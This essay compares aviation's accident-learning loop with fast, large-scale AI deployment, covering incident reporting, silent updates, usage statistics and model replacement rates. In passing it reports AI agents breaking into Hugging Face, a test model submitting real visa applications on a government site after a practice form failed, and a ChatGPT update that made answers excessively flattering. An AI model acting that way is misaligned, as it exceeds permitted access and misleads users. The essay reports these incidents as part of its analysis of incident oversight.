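# Rapid global deployment of AI and whether safety can still be learned from accidents

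## How earlier technologies learned from accidents, and how AI deployment differs

Most technologies that people now regard as safe became safe through use. Airliners, cars and medicines harmed people in ways their designers had not foreseen. Investigators worked out why, and manufacturers and regulators changed the design or the rules so that the same harm became rarer. This method works best when a technology spreads slowly enough for investigators to understand an accident before many more people face the same hazard.

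Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can spread faster than many earlier technologies did. A chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people within months, and its provider can change it overnight without touching users' devices. All its users talk to copies of one model, and some deliberately try to make it fail. Researchers disagree about whether trial and error is still enough to make AI safe. Some think it is, because AI is still spreading slowly in hospitals, courts and other settings where an error can kill someone or deny them a legal right. Others think it no longer suffices, because some failures would happen too fast, or do too much damage, for anyone to learn from them in time.

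Aviation is the usual example of learning from accidents, and the AI industry uses it too. On 15 September 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a conference that some accidents are unavoidable with new technology. According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he wants AI companies to learn from each one as US aviation does through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes.

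### The learning loop in commercial aviation

A learning loop is the process by which people notice a technology's failures, find their causes, devise fixes and get those fixes to every copy in use. It starts with exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could occur, which analysts count in flights, miles, patient-years or messages. The hazard rate is the probability of a given harm per unit of exposure. If any step in the loop fails, accidents continue and the hazard rate stays the same.

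The crash of TWA Flight 514 shows how learning from incidents can fail near the end of the process, when a lesson has to be shared. On 1 December 1974, the plane was approaching Dulles airport outside Washington in poor visibility when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. It hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the NTSB then discovered that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

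The FAA responded by paying NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. NASA doesn't punish pilots or investigate crashes, so pilots risk little by reporting to it. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, someone who inadvertently breaks a rule avoids a fine or a suspended licence if they report it within ten days. This protection doesn't apply if the case involves a crime, an accident or incompetence, or if the FAA has found another violation by that person in the previous five years. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. Staff remove the reporter's identity and alert whoever can act on the problem, though the system cannot order anyone to fix it. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and sent out more than 8,150 alerts.

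Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent another accident; others settle blame and liability. *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gives deadlines of 30 days for a preliminary report and 12 months for a final one. Many countries miss them. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that states had completed only 63% of reports as the convention requires for investigations from 2019 to 2023, ranging from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States to 19% in Africa. Investigations routinely take more than a year.

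Airlines also no longer wait for crashes to find safety problems. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins describes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, unions and government set up in 1997 on the understanding that airlines would not compete on safety. Its members pool their data, and analysts now also study flight recorder data from uneventful flights, for example to find a runway where planes have begun to come in too fast.

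The long-run results are remarkable. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Jan Reig Torra counted deaths per passenger boarding worldwide. Barnett prefers that measure to deaths per mile or per hour because it answers the question a person holding a boarding pass would ask. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives the series:

| Period | One death per |
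|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, or about 7% a year, which halves it each decade. The count includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, according to ICAO. At the 1970s level of risk, about 14,000 of them would have died. In fact, 387 died, 260 of them in a single accident.

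It is harder to establish how much of the fall in deaths came from learning from accidents. Barnett and Reig Torra focused more on measuring the trend than on explaining it, and Barnett credits a mix of better equipment, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB. The gaps between countries suggest that knowing a lesson doesn't guarantee applying it. Deaths per boarding in 2018–2022 were 36.5 times as frequent in the group of countries with the worst records as in the group with the best, and Barnett says those with the worst records could in theory catch up faster by using what others have already learned.

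Even leaders in aviation safety can be slow to fix a problem they have noticed. In 2023 the FAA appointed an independent team to review a run of close calls in the United States, and it pointed to old technology, thin funding and a shortage of air traffic controllers. New equipment and trained staff take years to arrive. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing more than 60 people. Ma (2025), in *An 'aerial version of Moore's Law' has dramatically improved safety*, quotes the aviation scientist Anthony Brickhouse, who was saddened by the collision but "wasn't shocked", given the near misses. This doesn't establish that the shortages caused the collision, but it does show that even a well-run reporting system gives little protection if an accident happens before the problems are fixed.

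### Harm before correction

A simple formula puts the parts of the loop together:

*harm before correction = exposure per day × hazard rate × (days to detect + days to fix + days for the fix to spread)*

The days to fix a failure include the time spent finding its cause. Engineers who run large online services already reason this way. Google Cloud advises them to rank risks by time to detect, time to repair, time between failures and effect on users. Exposure per day multiplied by the hazard rate gives failures per day, which is the reciprocal of the time between failures.

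Two invented cases show how scale affects the time it takes for a fault to appear. An airliner type makes 2,000 flights a day and has a fault that causes a fatal crash once in 200,000 flights. The first crash comes after about 100 days on average, though there is a better than one-in-three chance of no crash in that time. A chatbot that answers a billion messages a day and has a fault at the same rate fails 5,000 times a day, and the first failure comes within seconds. The delays in the table are also invented.

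| | Airliner type | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure per day | 2,000 flights | 1 billion messages |
| Hazard rate | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Failures per day | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Average wait for the first failure | 100 days | 17 seconds |
| Days to detect + fix + spread | 100 + 60 + 30 | 30 + 3 + 1 |
| Failures before correction | 1.9 | 170,000 |

Nobody overlooks an airliner crash, so the time to detect the airliner's fault is the wait for the first one. Regulators can then ground every aircraft of that type, which cuts exposure to zero and prevents the 0.9 further crashes that would have followed on average. The chatbot's failures cause harm and provide evidence sooner, starting on the first day, but the provider can learn from them only once someone recognises them, which takes a month in this example. Detecting the fault within a day would have cut the total from 170,000 failures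 to 25,000, while a faster repair could have prevented at most 15,000.

The two totals measure different things. A crash may kill everyone on board, while a chatbot's wrong answer usually hurts nobody, so a fair comparison would count only the answers that led to an injury or a loss. The formula also assumes constant use. If the chatbot's traffic doubled at an even pace over the 34 days, the failures would total about 255,000. An expected number of failures is also a poor guide when a single failure would be intolerable, which is the case that most worries people who think trial and error is no longer adequate.

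### Four features of AI deployment

Rapid deployment quickly exposes many people to a product's faults, which can make rare faults easier to find. A fault too rare to appear in any test can show up within hours when a system handles a billion messages, and the provider soon has enough examples to look for a pattern. A new aircraft type may need years of flying to reveal as much. But investigators do not work faster because a product has spread faster. By the time they understand a fault, many people may have encountered it and come to depend on the product, and a newly trained model may already have replaced the one they studied, making their findings out of date.

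The second feature is that providers can change an AI system remotely and silently. A server-side update, made on the provider's own computers, can deliver a fix to every user almost at once. If the fix is faulty, a rollback restores the previous version just as fast. Airlines cannot retrain their pilots or rewire their fleets that quickly. Open-weight models, which are published for download, lack this advantage because their makers can neither update nor withdraw the copies that other people hold.

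But the same mechanism can deliver a regression, a new version that does worse at something the old one did well, without anyone outside the company knowing that the version has changed. An investigator then cannot be sure that the system being examined is the one that failed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked at nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine give their models dated or numbered version names, and most publish safety test results. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now in use is the one that was tested. Six have terms of service that restrict independent benchmarking or may discourage it.

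Changes of this kind seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an experiment that sent a tiny request every hour, for more than four months, to 189 access points run by ten providers, and watched for shifts in the probabilities that the models assigned to the next word or word fragment. It turned up 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. Two companies, when asked, declined to give details. Some changes matter a good deal to users: *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a measurement from 2023 in which the share of GPT-4's computer code that ran exactly as delivered dropped from 52% to 10% in three months, with no new version number. (Stray formatting around sound code would lower that figure too, but a program that relied on the old output would have broken either way.)

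Faults are easier to diagnose when every copy of an AI model is identical, because whatever an investigator learns from one copy holds for all of them, whereas each pilot has to learn a lesson separately and may forget it. But identical copies also share every fault, so they are open to common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many supposedly separate units fail together. A second opinion from the same model therefore adds little, and one from a rival company's model helps less than one would expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem.

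Finally, adversaries deliberately try to make a system fail. They look for weak points far more persistently than ordinary users, so a provider that watches them, or pays them to report what they find, learns of faults that might have taken years to surface by chance. But a fault that chance would trigger once in 200,000 messages can occur as often as an attacker likes once the attacker knows how to trigger it, so a low hazard rate so far is weak evidence about next week. Publishing a lesson also informs attackers. Aviation has adversaries too. According to IATA, reports of spoofing, in which someone feeds aircraft false satellite-navigation signals, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. But most aviation hazards are still things like ice and fatigue, which do not adapt when engineers find a remedy.

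### Reporting and investigating AI failures

Much therefore depends on who is looking for failures. Volunteers have copied one part of aviation's system, the public record of what went wrong. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest such collections, covers cases ranging from a patrol robot that drove away homeless people to a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI records have no specialist teams behind them like those who work out why an aircraft crashed.

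Some laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but they have large gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, describes how reporting rules applied to the break-in. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with competitors. TWA 514 exposed a similar gap in sharing. Kara recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses, require outside investigation of serious cases, and try out legal protection for companies that come forward early.

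US officials and legislators are now working on some of this. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice copy of a government form, had found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. None went through. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's AI task force responded by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately and by putting a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. In November DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported a proposal in Congress for a standing board. The board's independence will matter. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation to argue that unless operators, regulators and investigators belong to separate institutions, operators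 tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

Boards and statutes deal with failures that somebody has already noticed. For everyday failures, Higgins suggests a button in every AI product that would send a report to both the company and a shared safety body modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The button would be cheap and would catch failures that companies now miss. But someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose and gets a plausible wrong number has no reason to press it, whereas a pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it happened.

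## ChatGPT's growth and what its users do with it

How many plausible wrong answers go unnoticed depends on how many people use chatbots and what they ask. OpenAI has published a good deal about both since launching ChatGPT in November 2022. Its figures measure the number of users better than they measure how often a mistake could hurt one of them.

### Counting users

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to over 800 million in October 2025, according to figures Altman gave at OpenAI's developer conference (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* includes two figures from between those dates, and the 2026 figures come from CTV News and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

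| Date | Users | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | Weekly ChatGPT users |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | Weekly ChatGPT users |
| August 2025 | 700 million | Weekly ChatGPT users |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million | Weekly ChatGPT users |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly ChatGPT users |
| July 2026 | Over 1 billion | Active users of OpenAI's models |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI's "collective" weekly users |

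The last two descriptions are looser than the earlier ones, so some of the apparent gain of 300 million between February and September 2026 may come from counting more products.

*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's usage statistics count people as active if they have sent a message in the previous seven days. Someone who asked for a pancake recipe once counts the same as someone who spent the whole week asking about a lump. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (Orland, 2025) notes that the totals count some people twice because they use more than one device or account. The totals also leave out people affected by answers they never asked for, such as a patient whose nurse consulted ChatGPT.

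Messages are a closer measure of exposure. In 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users exchanged over 18 billion messages a week with it, or about 26 each, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* OpenAI sampled one in a thousand of the accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026 and found that users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Only the earliest of those accounts were old enough to contribute to the six-month figure.

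Use of OpenAI's models through other companies' software has grown faster than ChatGPT's own audience. Developers pay OpenAI to run its models inside their products, and OpenAI measures this use in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By Altman's figures, it rose thirtyfold, from 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 to 6 billion in October 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users increased eightfold. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI put it at more than 15 billion. Many people who use these products may not know that they are using an OpenAI model.

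### What people ask

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer product from its launch to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack. Their sample, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, was 1.58 million messages taken at random from over 1.1 million conversations. A language model labelled each message by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read the messages. The team checked the model's labelling against human judgements on a separate set of conversations.

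Three topics made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use: practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%). In the year to June 2025, work messages grew 3.4-fold and non-work messages eightfold, raising the non-work share from 53% to 73%.

Relationships and personal reflection accounted for just 1.9% of messages in the ChatGPT sample, although a *Harvard Business Review* article had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on online forums. At 18 billion messages a week, 1.9% is still about 340 million.

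OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data series, with a million messages a month from adult users and the same labelling instructions. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the October 2026 release:

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
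| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness, has been the largest category every month since March 2025. People aged 65 and over sent 2.7% of messages in September 2026, three times their share in July 2024.

These are shares of a growing total, so a falling percentage doesn't mean that people do less of something. The series also leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns. Part of the steep fall in programming's share probably reflects programmers moving to Codex and similar tools. The sample also excludes people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on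 their data, so it could easily miss someone who gave up on ChatGPT after it harmed them.

The 2025 study also sorted messages by what the user wanted. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to produce something, and 11% did neither, as in play or personal reflection. Anthropic's Economic Index, from the same month, found people increasingly handing whole tasks to its Claude models, though it counted only conversations that matched a job task. The difference between asking for advice and handing over a task matters for safety because someone who asks for advice still has to decide what to do with it. But neither company's categories show whether an answer was right or what happened after the conversation ended.

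### The case that dangerous uses spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI has not spread through the parts of life where errors are most dangerous. The billions of messages sent to ChatGPT don't establish that it has. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing their habits to use those products.

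Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues had earlier collected about 50 kinds of software that predict what individuals will do, for example whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually with a few hand-picked variables, and none used transformers, the design behind ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason why developers use simpler methods. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate in testing everything that could go wrong in use.

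Their example is a tool from Epic, a seller of hospital record systems, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so the test data contained part of the answer. The case is good evidence that validation is hard, but weaker evidence that this difficulty keeps bad tools out of hospitals, since hospitals were already using this one.

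Regulation also slows the spread of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and to the European Union's AI Act, and they expect governments to add rules as new dangers appear. Regulators learned from an accident in the traditional way after the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged and automated trading probably played a part. They responded by introducing circuit breakers that halt trading.

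Self-driving cars show how limits on deployment affect learning. Developers put cars on the road, collected data, improved the software and then drove in harder conditions. A game-playing program can repeat that cycle millions of times in a few hours. With cars it took over two decades, because a crash can kill and developers could expand only by a limited amount each round. If the same holds for other dangerous uses of AI, exposure will grow no faster than developers learn, which is roughly what happened in aviation.

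Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a product's availability from its use. A company can release a product to a billion people overnight, but people take much longer to reorganise their work around it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. That is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. Generative AI reached people faster than the personal computer, which 20% of Americans had adopted after three years. But a computer cost much more than a free chatbot, and its owners may have spent more time using it.

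That survey is more than two years old, and businesses have bought a lot of AI since. By late September 2026, 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Like the number of weekly users, this figure doesn't measure how much people use AI, because a firm counts the same whether its staff use it for everything or hardly at all.

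Both men have since restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. The 2025 essay presented slow adoption largely as protection, while the newer one covers more of its drawbacks, such as clinical trials that hold up drugs AI may help discover, or resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want society to become better able to absorb failures and recover from them, and call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

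Critics object to the whole comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes far larger than those of earlier technologies. That claim concerns future systems, whereas the evidence on adoption concerns present ones, so both sides could be right about different decades. The paper also suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but readers' motives don't affect whether its argument is sound.

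### Adoption by hospitals, governments and armed forces

Official adoption partly supports the argument that AI spreads slowly. A US health department survey found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. That is not slow, but the fastest-growing uses were billing and scheduling, where an error is less likely to injure anyone.

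Governments have moved quickly to make chatbots available to their staff. In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to get the business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offered Google's Gemini to about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between access and use applies here, because the number of people who use the site for anything that matters could be a few thousand or far more.

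Unlike a sepsis alarm, a general-purpose chatbot has no single approved task. Even if heavy use consists mostly of drafting emails, an official who has the chatbot open for that can also ask it whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. An organisation that approves the tool may not know about every use it has allowed.

### High-stakes use that nobody approved

The argument that high-stakes uses of AI spread slowly is weakest for private use. A use is high-stakes if an error can cause death, injury, large financial loss or loss of rights. A hospital that wants software to recommend drug doses must buy it, test it and satisfy regulators, but a patient can ask ChatGPT for a dose without any of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

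In January 2026 OpenAI said that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. In the 2025 sample from Chatterji and colleagues, 5.7% of messages concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. People also use personal accounts for healthcare work. OpenAI listed health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks on consumer accounts in early 2026. Some employers may have agreed to this, but a personal account isn't covered by the contract and checks that a hospital would normally require of a supplier.

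In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that came to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. If the same shares applied to 1.2 billion users, the numbers would be 1.8 million and 840,000. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are difficult to detect and measure because they are rare, so all of these figures are rough.

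Many of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and some may have found help through it, so the figures also don't show how many people it harmed. But no health authority had approved a general chatbot for regular contact with more than a million people at risk of suicide. Any change to how the model responds, such as the April 2025 update that made it excessively flattering, reaches all of them at once.

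With agents, the problem extends from advice to actions. Codex had over 2 million weekly users earlier in 2026, by OpenAI's count. By late September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a companion product for office tasks, had more than 35 million between them, the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported. The same week, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that stay on around the clock. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can operate the user's computer with permission, and keeps working while the user is away, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). One instruction to such an agent can lead to hundreds of actions, so the number of messages understates exposure. Someone who gives an agent access to an email account or a company's code may also be putting at risk customers and colleagues who had no say in the decision.

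Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people don't always act on ChatGPT's answers. Someone given a wrong dose may check the packet, and most of the very dangerous drugs require a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist can catch the error before it causes injury. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, which leaves room for unpleasant surprises. Their reply works well for prescription drugs, but less well when a suicidal person is talking only to ChatGPT or an AI agent has already sent a payment.

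The argument that AI spreads slowly seems right about decisions that institutions make, but much less convincing about decisions that individuals make with a chatbot's help. Regulators control institutional decisions through licences and procurement. They have few comparable controls over individual decisions, where use has grown fastest.

### From weekly users to high-stakes exposures

A worked example gives a sense of the scale for health alone. It rests on four assumptions:

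- All 1.2 billion of OpenAI's weekly users use ChatGPT. This is probably too high, since the figure may include people who use only other products.
- Each user sends 25.7 messages a week, the average in 2025. This may be too low, since people send more as they gain experience.
- Health, fitness, beauty and self-care still make up 5.7% of messages, as in the 2025 sample.
- One in ten of those messages is high-stakes, for instance because it concerns a dose, a dangerous symptom or whether to go to hospital. This is a guess.

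The first two assumptions give about 31 billion messages a week. The third reduces that to 1.76 billion about health and related subjects, and the fourth to 176 million that are high-stakes. Airlines carry about 96 million passengers a week, so on these assumptions people send ChatGPT almost two such messages for every airline passenger.

The guess about seriousness makes the largest difference:

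| Share of health messages that are high-stakes | High-stakes messages per week | Injuries per week at 1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 million | 35 |
| 10% | 176 million | 176 |
| 25% | 440 million | 440 |

The hazard rate in the last column is also invented. It is the combined chance that an answer is wrong, the user acts on it and injury follows. People often send several messages about one problem, so there are fewer separate decisions at risk than messages. The totals also leave out any injuries that good answers prevented, and these could well outnumber the injuries caused.

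If chatbot advice injured 176 people, they would be scattered across dozens of countries, unlike the victims of an airliner crash, and most of their doctors would have no reason to ask where they got the idea. OpenAI could narrow the range by counting serious questions separately. Its published categories group questions about chest pain with questions about skincare, so outsiders have to guess how many are serious.

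## New aircraft types and new AI model generations

The estimate of injuries from chatbot health advice assumed a constant hazard rate, but the rate usually changes as a product ages. New airliner types tend to have more accidents per flight in their first years than later, because crews are still learning to fly them and manufacturers are correcting faults that testing missed. If AI models follow the same pattern, a company that replaces its models every few months could keep its users in the dangerous early period indefinitely.

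### Why new aircraft types have more accidents at first

Test flights are too few to reveal rare faults. A test programme of 2,000 flights has a 1 in 500 chance of revealing a fault that causes a crash once in a million flights. Test pilots also know the aircraft far better than the airline crews who will fly it tired, at night and in bad weather. Some of the habits those crews learned on older types no longer work, and their instructors have little more experience with the new type than they do. Over the first few years of service, accidents and near misses expose the worst problems, regulators order changes to every aircraft of the type, and airlines rewrite their training.

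A small number of flights can exaggerate the early peak. If a type makes 50,000 flights in its first year and crashes once, its accident rate that year is 20 per million flights, even if its true rate is one per million. A type that was unlucky early will look safer in later years even if nobody has learned anything from the crash.

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, brought digital fly-by-wire to airliners. Computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces and stop the aircraft from exceeding certain limits, such as the angle at which it would stall. Three A320s crashed in the type's first four years, killing 182 people, and these crashes led to changes.

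In June 1988 an Air France crew flew an Airbus A320 low and slow past the crowd at an air show in Habsheim, in eastern France, with 136 people on board. The aircraft sank to about 30 feet with its engines idling, and the crew added power too late to clear the trees beyond the runway. Three passengers died. The computers kept the aircraft from stalling but could not make up for its lack of height. The investigators recommended that airlines keep passengers off demonstration flights and that crews survey display sites beforehand. The captain disputed their account of the crash.

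In February 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 came down short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. The crew had left the automation in a mode that held the engines at idle, and they noticed the falling speed too late. An A320's thrust levers stay still when the computers change engine power, so the pilots lacked a cue that many older aircraft provided. India grounded the airline's A320s for months. A320 training later put much more weight on checking which mode the automation is in.

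In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 crashed at Mont Sainte-Odile, near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators could not be certain of the cause, but they thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and had instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which was three or four times as fast. The display showed "3.3" for the angle and "33" for the rate. Airbus changed the display to show the rate in four digits. The airline had not fitted its A320s with a system that warns of approaching ground, and French regulators made such systems compulsory after the crash.

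According to the official accounts, the fly-by-wire computers worked as intended in all three crashes. They were meant to prevent pilots from losing control, and each aircraft was still controllable when it hit trees or the ground. The new technology had reduced a familiar hazard, but it had also changed how crews worked, which created opportunities for a different kind of mistake.

### Whether later jets started from a lower level

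Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations. The table gives the last ten-year average that Airbus plots for each.

| Jet generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Jet engines, dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
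| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with built-in limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

These averages can't show an early peak. The curve for generation 4 begins in 1997 with an average of its first ten years. But Airbus also compares accident rates by cause over the whole period since 1958, which includes each generation's early years. Crashes in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer per flight in generation 3 than in generation 2, and crashes from loss of control were 91% rarer in generation 4 than in generation 3. Later generations therefore either started with lower accident rates or improved so quickly that their early years hardly affected the overall rate.

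The safety advantage of the newest jets also grew with time. According to Aerossurance's *Airbus Report*, generation 4 jets had half the fatal accident rate of generation 3 in the edition covering accidents to 2013. Their rate is now less than a third of generation 3's. This could mean engineers and crews were still learning 25 years after the A320's debut, or that older jets had passed to airlines with weaker safety records.

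Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its own aircraft make 79% of generation 4 flights. Some of its choices also make the newest jets look safer. Airbus counts the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in its first two years, as generation 3. A Boeing 787, which is a generation 4 jet, crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, but Airbus left the crash out because investigators had not yet established the cause. Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights in 2025 and fewer in earlier years, so including that crash would raise their ten-year rate by at least a tenth. The gap between generations 3 and 4 would remain even if Airbus moved the MAX to generation 4 and included the 787 crash.

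Much of what aviation has learned outlasts any particular aircraft type. Designers of a new jet must follow certification rules written after earlier crashes, and their aircraft fly between airports with better radar and procedures. Airlines can also fit some new equipment, such as terrain warning systems, to old aircraft.

### How often OpenAI replaces its models

Airlines have flown A320s for 38 years. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and its next flagship generation, GPT-6 Astra, 13 months later. It released at least GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.5 and 5.6 in between, so a new model replaced the previous one about every 11 weeks.

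OpenAI publishes a system card, a document describing safety tests and their results, for each major model. Since September 2026, the dates on its cards and updates have been even closer together. These documents are *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Days since the previous card or update |
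|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | – |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 19 |
| 7 October | Updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 15 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | 19 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 22 |

OpenAI sells several models at once, so not every entry replaces the one above it. The most capable line, Astra, went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 in 75 days. At that pace, an investigation report on GPT-6 Astra that met aviation's one-year deadline could come out four or five Astra models later.

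### Learning time and replacement time

A simple model shows when fast replacement matters. Suppose a new type starts with a hazard rate ten times its floor, the level it would reach after long use. The excess then decays exponentially with time constant τ, the time in which 63% of it disappears. If a new type replaces the old one every T years and all the learning starts again, the average hazard rate is

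*average ÷ floor = 1 + 9(τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))*

The ten-to-one ratio is invented, and so are the learning times in this table.

| Learning time τ | Replaced every | Average hazard, as a multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 6 months | 9.0 |
| 2 years | 75 days | 9.6 |
| 18 days (0.05 years) | 6 months | 1.9 |
| 18 days (0.05 years) | 75 days | 3.2 |

How well safety can be learned from accidents depends on the ratio of learning time to replacement time. A model that lasts six months can do as well as an airliner that lasts 20 years if its makers learn 40 times as fast. Heavy use makes that plausible for some faults, such as writing code that won't run, which programmers will complain about within hours. But heavy use doesn't speed up a harm that takes a year to develop in each person, such as growing dependence on a chatbot for company. A model can therefore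 have a learning time of days for one fault and years for another, and its users may face a hazard close to the floor for broken code while the hazard of dependence remains near its initial level.

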